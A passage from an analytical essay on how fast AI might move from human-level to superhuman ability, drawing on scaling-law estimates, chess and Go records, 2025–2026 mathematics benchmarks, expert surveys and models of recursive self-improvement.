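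This is consistent with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. The switch to transformers came before 2019, and they too found only small gains from later designs, though they ran no experiments on data. Patel and Han worked at a fairly small scale, so they could have missed improvements that matter mainly in large models, and they call it naive to conclude that all the work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of the gains, but cautions that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates almost tenfold.

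Architecture may be starting to matter more again. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) describes 2022 to 2024 as a period of larger models and more data, but mentions bigger changes since then, including a new attention method from DeepSeek and an optimiser called Muon.

### From loss to ability

Suppose that reducible loss falls as computation to the power −0.05, and that somebody invents an architecture with an efficiency multiplier of 10. Since

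10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89,

the new design removes about 11% of the reducible loss. The next tenfold improvement removes 11% of what remains, or a little under 10% of the original amount. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093, each step would remove about 19% of the remainder. The gains shrink either way, which seems to support the claim that better architectures add less and less.

But loss is a measure of prediction, and a small reduction can make a large difference to what a model can do. The measure of capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is closer to ability. It works much like Elo. A model's expected score on a test is

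score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty))),

where a depends on the test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same method, with a different scale, for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The capability of the best models has risen in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, even though the method for estimating it uses no information about dates or computation. Progress probably sped up in 2024. In the best fit, the yearly rise went from about 0.35 units to 0.69 in April. The 2025 study links the faster progress partly to reasoning models, though they appeared several months later.

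Ho and colleagues also compared capability with METR's 50% time horizons. The two were closely related:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58).

A steady rise of 0.55 units a year therefore makes the horizon about 7.6 times longer every year. We can use the same formula to estimate what better architectures might add to capability. With k = 0.168, a tenfold multiplier adds 0.168 × ln(10) ≈ 0.39 units, or about eight months of progress at the average rate. The table starts from a model with a one-hour horizon.

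| Efficiency multiplier | Reducible loss left | Capability gained | Time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 89% | 0.39 | 4.2 hours |
| 100 | 79% | 0.77 | 17 hours |
| 1,000 | 71% | 1.16 | 72 hours |

With each row, loss falls by less than it did in the row before and capability rises by the same amount, but the horizon grows by more hours. Returns diminish in the sense that a tenfold gain in efficiency lengthens the horizon only about fourfold, but not in a way that would keep a machine close to human ability.

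The numbers are rough, because the loss and the capability come from different sets of models, and each step would lengthen the horizon by 2.8 to 5.5 times, depending on which Llama family k comes from. A 72-hour horizon on METR's tasks also wouldn't mean three days of good scientific judgement. A tenfold multiplier is a lot to expect from architecture, since all the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than that combined.

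### Chess on the same hardware

A chess program searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation to judge the positions it reaches. More computing power mainly improves the search, while a better evaluation can improve the program on the same hardware. At the 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power that Thompson and colleagues estimated, each doubling is worth

242 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 73 points.

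Inverting the formula gives an efficiency multiplier of 10^(G/242) for an evaluation that gains G points without faster hardware. A gain of 73 points is equivalent to doubling computing power, and a gain of 100 points to multiplying it by about 2.6. In 2020, for example, Stockfish's developers gave the program, one of the strongest, a small neural network to judge positions. It searched more slowly on the same processors but played clearly better.

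The home programs of 1997 that Erdil discusses in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* were rated about 2,450, and Kasparov about 2,800. By this formula, closing the gap would have taken 28 times as much computing power, or an evaluation with a multiplier of 28. But the formula may overstate the effect of computing power, because programs and computers were improving together when they produced these ratings.

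Hernandez and Brown quote an earlier study by Grace, which found that over several decades, gains from better algorithms in chess, Go and three other areas of computing were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Most of the algorithmic gains came as small improvements, as Hanson would expect. Grace regarded the estimates as optimistic, partly because people tend to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

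Progress on algorithms in general has slowed. According to *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34% of the families already known. Both rates fell in later decades. Researchers may have found the easy improvements first, but some algorithms had also reached a proven limit. For instance, there is a minimum number of steps needed to sort a list by comparing its items. There is no similar proof that today's learning methods are close to the best possible.

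### Designs that the tests could miss

Researchers can compare only the designs they have, and most of those are close relatives of the transformer. These designs could all be at the local optimum that one of Erdil's readers described. Automated searches haven't yet solved this problem. The search that produced the Evolved Transformer combined parts that people had already invented. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) notes that automated searches have found designs that outperform human ones, but that some of these, such as the image network EfficientNet, don't always scale well.

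A very different design would also start at a disadvantage. Developers test new ideas in small models because large ones are expensive, so they might reject a design whose benefits appear only at scale. They might also train it badly. For years researchers thought that a simple optimiser called SGD was much worse than the standard one for training transformers, until a later study found that it did almost as well with better settings.

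The tests may also measure the wrong things for an AGI. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on passages of only 128 tokens, about a paragraph, but a better memory helps most with long texts. These comparisons also wouldn't show the benefit of a design that could keep learning after training, as Hassabis thinks an AGI must, because they measure how well a model predicts text once its training has stopped.

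## Records of AI systems measured against people

We can learn little about how a model compares with a person from how well it predicts text. Researchers have compared machines with people directly for decades, most thoroughly in games. The records from games show how long machines took to get from the level of a weak human player to that of the best, and whether their improvement slowed when they reached it.

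### Chess and Go

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by Grace, dates the first complete chess program to 1957 and puts it at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2,902, higher than any human rating, so chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was the better player overall.

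Chess programs improved about as fast after they surpassed people as before. Their ratings rose by about 43 points a year before that point, and by 47 points a year from Rybka to July 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558. Both rates are rough, because the 1957 rating has no known source and modern programs mostly play each other.

How long AI takes to cross the range of human ability depends on the starting point. At 43 rating points a year, a chess program takes 48 years to get from beginner level to Kasparov's rating in 2006, but only 15 from the level of a weak professional. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes a wider difference in Go. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional on equal terms, and six months later AlphaGo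 beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. The crossing therefore took about twenty years counted from the 1997 program, or six months counted from September 2015.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that AI took more than thirty years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players. Programs were already better than beginners by 1987, and Grace dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May and a new version appeared in October. The new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him. If odds multiply, as they do in the Elo system, the new version's odds against Ke Jie were about eight times (89/11) the old version's. It would therefore be expected to win most of its games against him if the old version could win more than 11% of its own.

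The times for other tasks vary as much. AI Impacts (2020) gives them for draughts and for ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a strategy video game.

| Task | From | To | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| Draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
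| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

By definition, an AGI matches capable professionals, so it would start near the top of the range of human ability. AI systems took months to cover the rest of that range in Go, but probably more than a decade in chess.

### How wide is the human range?

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument that a machine might take decades to reach the level of a village idiot and then pass Einstein almost immediately convincing until he saw Grace's records. Yudkowsky drew intelligence as a line with a mouse at one end, a chimpanzee further along, and then a village idiot and Einstein very close together. He expected the gap between any two people to be tiny compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, because all human brains have nearly the same design.

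AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that people differ enormously in performance even though their brains are similar. For example, the physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Harmful mutations could explain such differences. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design, or that adding a random part would improve it. Similarly, a brain-dead person has nearly the same brain architecture as a healthy one, but nobody thinks it would be easy to turn the first into the second.

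If this is right, we can learn very little from differences between people about how hard it is to improve a mind. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* therefore rejects the inference that, because human brains are similar, AI will quickly cross the range of human ability. The argument doesn't show that the crossing must be slow, though.

Alexander considers another explanation, that brains evolved for tasks very unlike chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She builds a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. Weak chess players might be using their brains in much the same way. This explanation fits driving less well, because people did evolve to recognise objects and move around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed stuck between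 the worst human drivers and the best.

The cars were also far better than people at some parts of driving, such as reacting quickly, and far worse at others, such as coping with ice. Perhaps machines spend little time at human level in any one skill, and only the average across their skills is near human level. Alexander was surprised that this average fell within the human range so often. Some of his readers on Slate Star Codex replied that people hold contests only where both sides have a chance, so nobody holds one between an accountant and a spreadsheet. Another reader pointed out that this explains why we notice machines near human level, but not why they take decades to get past it.

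Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long machines would take to get from the village idiot's level of intelligence to Einstein's. He could still be right about a machine that thinks more like people do, but no record yet supports that.

### Mathematics in five years

Language models have crossed much of the human range in mathematics far faster than earlier programs did in chess. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives the main steps for OpenAI's models:

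| Date | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | School word problems | 55% (children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%) |
| 2023 | Mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance test | 700 out of 800 |
| Mid-2023 | Hard problems from school competitions | 23% |
| Late 2024 | The same | 95% |
| 2026 | Problems that no mathematician had solved | Several hundred claimed solutions |

Mathematics suits machines unusually well, because its answers are right or wrong and a model can learn from each attempt.

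FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems that can take experts weeks to solve. In July 2025, the best model scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro then raised the record to 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

That last score comes from a corrected set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 the institute corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another 7. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the remaining 43 private, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. If all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the highest possible score on the old set would have been 62%. The corrections may account for some of the final rise, but not for the rise from 6% to 38%.

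OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems used in the earlier tests, along with their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. The samples are too small for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign that OpenAI's access helped.

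FrontierMath problems require only an answer, which a model might reach by incomplete reasoning. The First Proof project tests whether systems can write full proofs. In October 2026 it gave five systems ten research problems, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and allowed each system 24 hours with no human help. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system wrote each one. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven problems for $36. ProofCouncil, a system that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) had reported that the best entrant in the previous round solved six or seven.

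Returns to computation clearly diminished. Astra's seven solutions cost about $5 each, and ProofCouncil's two additional ones cost about $926 each. Even so, $1,888 in total is a small price for nine research-level proofs in fields as far apart as topology and statistics. Few mathematicians, if any, could produce all nine in a day.

The proofs were worse as pieces of writing. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for exposition. The one system built on a freely downloadable model, Kimi K3, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution it submitted, so spending more on computation evidently didn't make up for a weaker model.

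### Problems that nobody had solved

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved at least 372 long-standing maths problems, using on average about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by its public models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published no data on the failures. The success rate was therefore around 9%. Only 127 of the solutions came with code that lets a computer check the logic.

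Even that check can leave doubts. In September OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, along with code in Lean, a proof-checking language. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the code didn't match the written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Later in October the company claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, exists in the mathematical sense. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, so other mathematicians can't yet judge it.

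Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, ran a more controlled test on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave every AI system the same $300 budget for each problem and accepted only solutions that Lean could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents the benchmark as a more rigorous way to use Erdős problems, which had become an informal test of AI.

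People have so far solved none of these open problems, so a score of 3% is better than it looks beside 97.6%. $300 might hire a mathematician for a day, and few mathematicians would expect to settle an open Erdős problem in that time. But mathematicians choose problems they think they can solve and may work on one for years, so a day's work on an assigned problem isn't a fair measure of their ability.

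### Old questions and extra attempts

A model may score well because it saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI also built a version from flaws discovered in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39% on it, according to *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*, a sceptical article on a company blog. The perfect score overstated what Astra could do with new flaws, though memory may not explain the whole difference, because the newer flaws might also be harder to exploit.

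Machines also tend to get test conditions that people don't. On FrontierMath, a model can run its own programs and use up to a million tokens on each problem, about as much text as several long novels. It may also get more than one attempt. In an analysis of competition problems, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved more than 67% of the problems at one high difficulty level, and solved every one at least once in four attempts. With a 67% chance per attempt, four independent attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time. The same results can therefore suggest that the model is nearly perfect or that it fails a third of the time. A student in an exam has to hand in a single answer, but a scientist can discard failed attempts, so the higher figure may be fairer for research if somebody can recognise the right answer.

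### Persuasion and research

Researchers prefer tasks they can score, so the records mostly cover games, mathematics and programming. Persuasion has looser rules, but its results can still be measured. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Superhuman performance therefore isn't limited to tasks with a single right answer, although an argument can persuade people without being sound.

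Open-ended research has been harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a different approach to their own question harshly. But the result fits METR's finding that researchers saw no use in the tests its models designed, and Naam's reading of OpenAI's internal research tasks, on which progress was slower than time horizons had suggested. In all three cases, the models did worse where someone had to judge whether the work was worthwhile. A scientist makes that judgement before starting, so a machine that can't make it would still need a person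 to direct its research.

### A profile of ten abilities

Scoring each ability separately is one way to test Grace's argument about uneven skills. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten abilities, following a widely used theory of intelligence, and adapts tests designed for people. Each ability counts for 10 points, and a total of 100 means the system matches a well-educated adult.

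| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Neither model could learn something new and keep it, as a person remembers the plot of a film. The models write tens of times faster than people, but their speed scores also depend on tests of reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

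The total treats the abilities as interchangeable. GPT-5's average is 57%, but its geometric mean and minimum are both zero because it scores zero on one ability. The average is probably more accurate for a question that a model can answer in one sitting, but the zero matters much more for a job in which a person learns from colleagues over months.

The scale caps each ability at 10 points, so it can't show how far a model exceeds people, but other records can. Experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which hardly any well-educated adult could do, while GPT-5 still scored zero for storing memories. A year later, models had produced claimed solutions to problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and Hassabis still listed better memory and continued learning among the things an AGI would need. So models moved far ahead of people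 in mathematics before matching them in memory, as expected from Grace's argument.

### Does AGI already exist?

Some people think the gaps no longer matter. Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that people's last advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies them. He also quotes the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which was smarter. An hour's conversation tests knowledge and quick reasoning well, but it can't show whether a system could run a laboratory for a year.

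Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the idea of a general intelligence modelled on people. In their view, people are good only at the kinds of task that mattered for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. Musk and Hassabis reply that the brain is general in principle, because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new tasks.

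*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper from the University of California, Riverside, argues that intelligence isn't a single scale. AI may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within one subject. On that view, AI may outperform people at more and more things without there being a moment when it reaches human level.

These are good reasons not to treat AGI as a natural boundary, but the term is still useful if we define it by the work a system can do. The results in research and long-term memory suggest that 2026 models can't yet do all the work of a capable professional, although they out-think nearly everyone in large parts of mathematics.

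### Superhuman mathematics and ordinary life

Smith writes that AI affected mathematicians' work before it affected truck drivers'. When Smith wrote this, a model had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, but slightly more people drove long-distance trucks than a decade earlier. People still commuted to work, few had lost their jobs to AI, and productivity was growing at a decent but unremarkable rate.

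The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as regulation. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, suspects intelligence itself has an upper limit. He compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where each improvement matters less once the ball is nearly spherical. He thinks clever people are fairly close to the limit, and that notes and computers already give them many of a machine's other advantages.

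Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a narrower, testable claim. They think many real events are so unpredictable that trained people already forecast them about as well as possible, and they predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections. Chaotic systems show how such a limit could arise. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

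Chess is evidence against a general limit near human ability, because chess programs kept improving at the same rate after they passed the world champion. But a chess player can see the whole position, whereas an election depends on facts that no forecaster can observe. The persuasion results are harder for the sceptics to dismiss. Smith once suggested that people might be near the theoretical maximum at putting ideas into language, but machines now seem to do at least one part of that, persuasion, better than people.

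Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much cleverer than one clever person. Companies can build data centres far faster than a country can raise more workers. A system could also combine thousands of small tricks when no single employee knows them all. His example is Zeiss, a German firm that makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, but AI that watched everyone at work might piece such a method together. It might also find patterns in nature too complicated for one person to explain to another. These gains would come from copying, speed and memory, the advantages Hanson set aside in his debate with Yudkowsky.

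The simplest reply to Smith is that most of the mathematics is very new. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* suggests that the results could take years to have an effect, and that there aren't enough mathematicians to absorb them all. Some may never be useful. *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a new method for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a language model's computing. For matrices with n rows and columns, the number of steps grows as n^2.25, compared with n^3 for the method taught in schools. If both formulas had the same constant in front, the new method would take a thousandth as many steps at n = 10,000. But its constant may be enormous, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

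## Expert surveys and forecasts

No machine has yet matched people at all intellectual work, so we have only forecasts of what would happen next. Some come from surveys of AI researchers, and others from models of how quickly AI systems might improve their successors.

### What AI researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to assume that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The experts then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Highly cited AI researchers gave lower medians of 5% and 50%.

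AI Impacts has put a similar question to researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the 2024 survey. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then estimate how likely it is that machines will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty, counting machines that are either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The median estimate for two years was 10% in both 2016 and 2022, while the median for thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022.

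The question is about a second, larger jump, after machines can do every task better than people. Such machines already out-think people, so a researcher could answer 10% and still expect the first AGI to be well ahead of us. The answers do suggest that most researchers don't expect the larger jump to follow within a couple of years.

AI Impacts also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including in AI, and this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2022, 54% of respondents gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers were just as split in interviews with 25 leading figures from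 AI companies and universities.

### How much are the answers worth?

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. For machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. That gap is more than twice the longest interval in the question about vastly better machines.

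The choice of respondents matters too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. The organisers of the 2023 survey checked for one form of this problem and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that the replies were skewed towards certain groups, but researchers who publish at AI conferences aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

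Forecasts can also be easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would eventually say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average answer was 23%. The institute presented this as the probability of the scenario, then changed the wording after critics objected, as a note to *Introducing LEAP* explains. An expert might answer 23% only because they expect the panel to disagree about what happened.

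Experts have also tended to underestimate recent progress. In April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% reliability took people 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, expected 3.5. If task length kept growing 7.6-fold a year, as the capability trend implies for tasks at 50% reliability, it would reach about 6 hours by then. The median expert expected it to take until 2030 to reach 8 hours, about the same proportional gain over three or four years as they expected in the last eight months of 2026.

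The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to be suspicious of the slower forecasts, but it doesn't justify applying a correction to every forecast, because the benchmarks mostly measure work that a computer can check, and a leap far beyond people would also require better judgement.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

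The *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates AI development through a series of milestones. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
| --- | --- |
| Automated coder | Replace all the programmers at a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best human researcher's judgement about experiments, making human researchers unnecessary |
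| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An AGI that matched capable professionals would probably arrive between the first milestone and the third. The time from AGI to superintelligence should therefore be shorter than the interval the group forecasts, which runs from automated coder to superintelligence.

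Chess gives some idea of how high the last bar is. If the median professional is rated 2,500 and the world champion 2,850, a superintelligent player would need 2,850 + 2 × 350 = 3,550. Chess programs overtook the best human players in about 2006 and reached 3,550 in about 2020. However, chess programs don't design better chess programs, whereas the model assumes that AI systems increasingly do AI research.

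Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave these chances in December 2025:

| Automated coder to superintelligence | Model with his estimates | His overall view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

His overall forecast is faster than the model's, mainly because the model leaves out AI systems that design and build hardware or automate the rest of the economy. He also thinks companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less computing power.

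The result depends heavily on "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and learn the most from each experiment. Once AI does all the coding, speeding it up further helps less and less, because experiments still need computing power. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but ideas become harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

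In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the newer model, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling take 1.2 times as long. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings then take

6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7) ≈ 19 months

in the first case, and

6 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1) / (1.2 − 1) ≈ 156 months,

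or 13 years, in the second. The full model is faster than this because it also includes growing computing power and better coding. Still, the contrast shows how much depends on a number that nobody has measured directly. In 38% of the simulations, taste alone was enough to make the doublings speed up.

The forecasters based their estimate of how fast taste improves partly on how quickly AI systems had crossed the human range on other measures. This is a reasonable starting point, but those crossings have taken anywhere from months to decades, depending on the task and on where one starts counting.

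*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a delay that the December model had omitted. Developers have to train a new AI model before they can benefit from most software improvements, and including this delay made the fastest takeoffs less likely. To allow for unforeseen bottlenecks, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, gave a 25% chance that the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI takes at least six months, regardless of the forecasting model's output. The group's forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a government restricting AI research or a company pausing it would lengthen the intervals.

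The forecasts have not been stable. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, a change the forecasters attributed more to fixing the model than to new evidence. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how they moved their dates earlier again in November 2026 after a METR report. Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not. The intervals come from the same model as the dates, so they deserve no more confidence.

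### Two calculations about feedback

Two papers from September 2026 ask whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine researchers led by Tom Cunningham of METR, concludes that the feedback isn't yet strong enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that it could be once AI does all the research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

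Cunningham and his co-authors multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of software on AI.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips. If it is below 1, progress gradually slows unless developers keep adding them.

The return to research captures diminishing returns by comparing how fast software efficiency grows with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is set at 1. The effect of software on AI is set at 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds 6.5 × ln(2) ≈ 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The feedback sustains itself if each point makes AI research about 15% more productive, since 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15.

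To estimate the actual effect, the authors compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Early in 2025, AI's benefit to programmers was too small to measure reliably. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. That works out at

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. The authors think the engineers probably overestimated. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the same calculation with those figures gives only 2% to 4%. On the other hand, an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise, and the authors think the effect has been growing.

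Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI has fully replaced human researchers. They assume that doubling software quality then doubles the effective number of AI researchers, even if the improvement makes each researcher more capable instead of cheaper to run.

| | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Chan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who does the research | People with help from AI | AI alone |
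| Return to research | 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Research effort after software efficiency doubles | Up by nearly half | Doubled |
| Progress without more people or chips | Slows | Accelerates |

So the two papers are mostly about different stages. Chan and colleagues agree that the feedback hasn't reached the threshold yet, and cite the other paper. Diminishing returns become decisive after full automation. With a return of 1, progress would then continue at a steady exponential rate, and with any higher return that rate would rise.

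The figures of 1.2 to 1.9 are central estimates from three areas of AI research, and the 90% range extends below 1 in two of them. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. In that case, the true return is lower.

### How fast could it go?

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. With their average estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and nine doublings are enough:

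4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After that, a year of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

The return to research here is λ / β, from the economists' model of research. The average is 1.40 for λ, the effect of more researchers, and 1.01 for β, the effect of ideas getting harder to find. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times faster, which is surprising, since researchers often duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, progress would not accelerate. If β were also lower, so that the ratio didn't change, progress would still speed up tenfold, but the speedup would take about 23 months.

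A shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration. If research effort depends equally on researchers and on chips for experiments, doubling the researchers without adding chips would raise research effort by only 41% (√2 ≈ 1.41). Chan and colleagues leave this constraint out of the calculation and say the evidence on it is mixed. Researchers might learn to predict from small experiments what will work in large models, but some improvements help only large models. A single training run can also take three months or more, longer than several of the later doublings in the calculation.

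The AI workforce could be large. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and in one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for what takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. They also note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, an early AGI might have an enormous lead over people in the amount of research it could do but a much smaller one in the quality of its ideas.

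### Better at AI research, or at everything?

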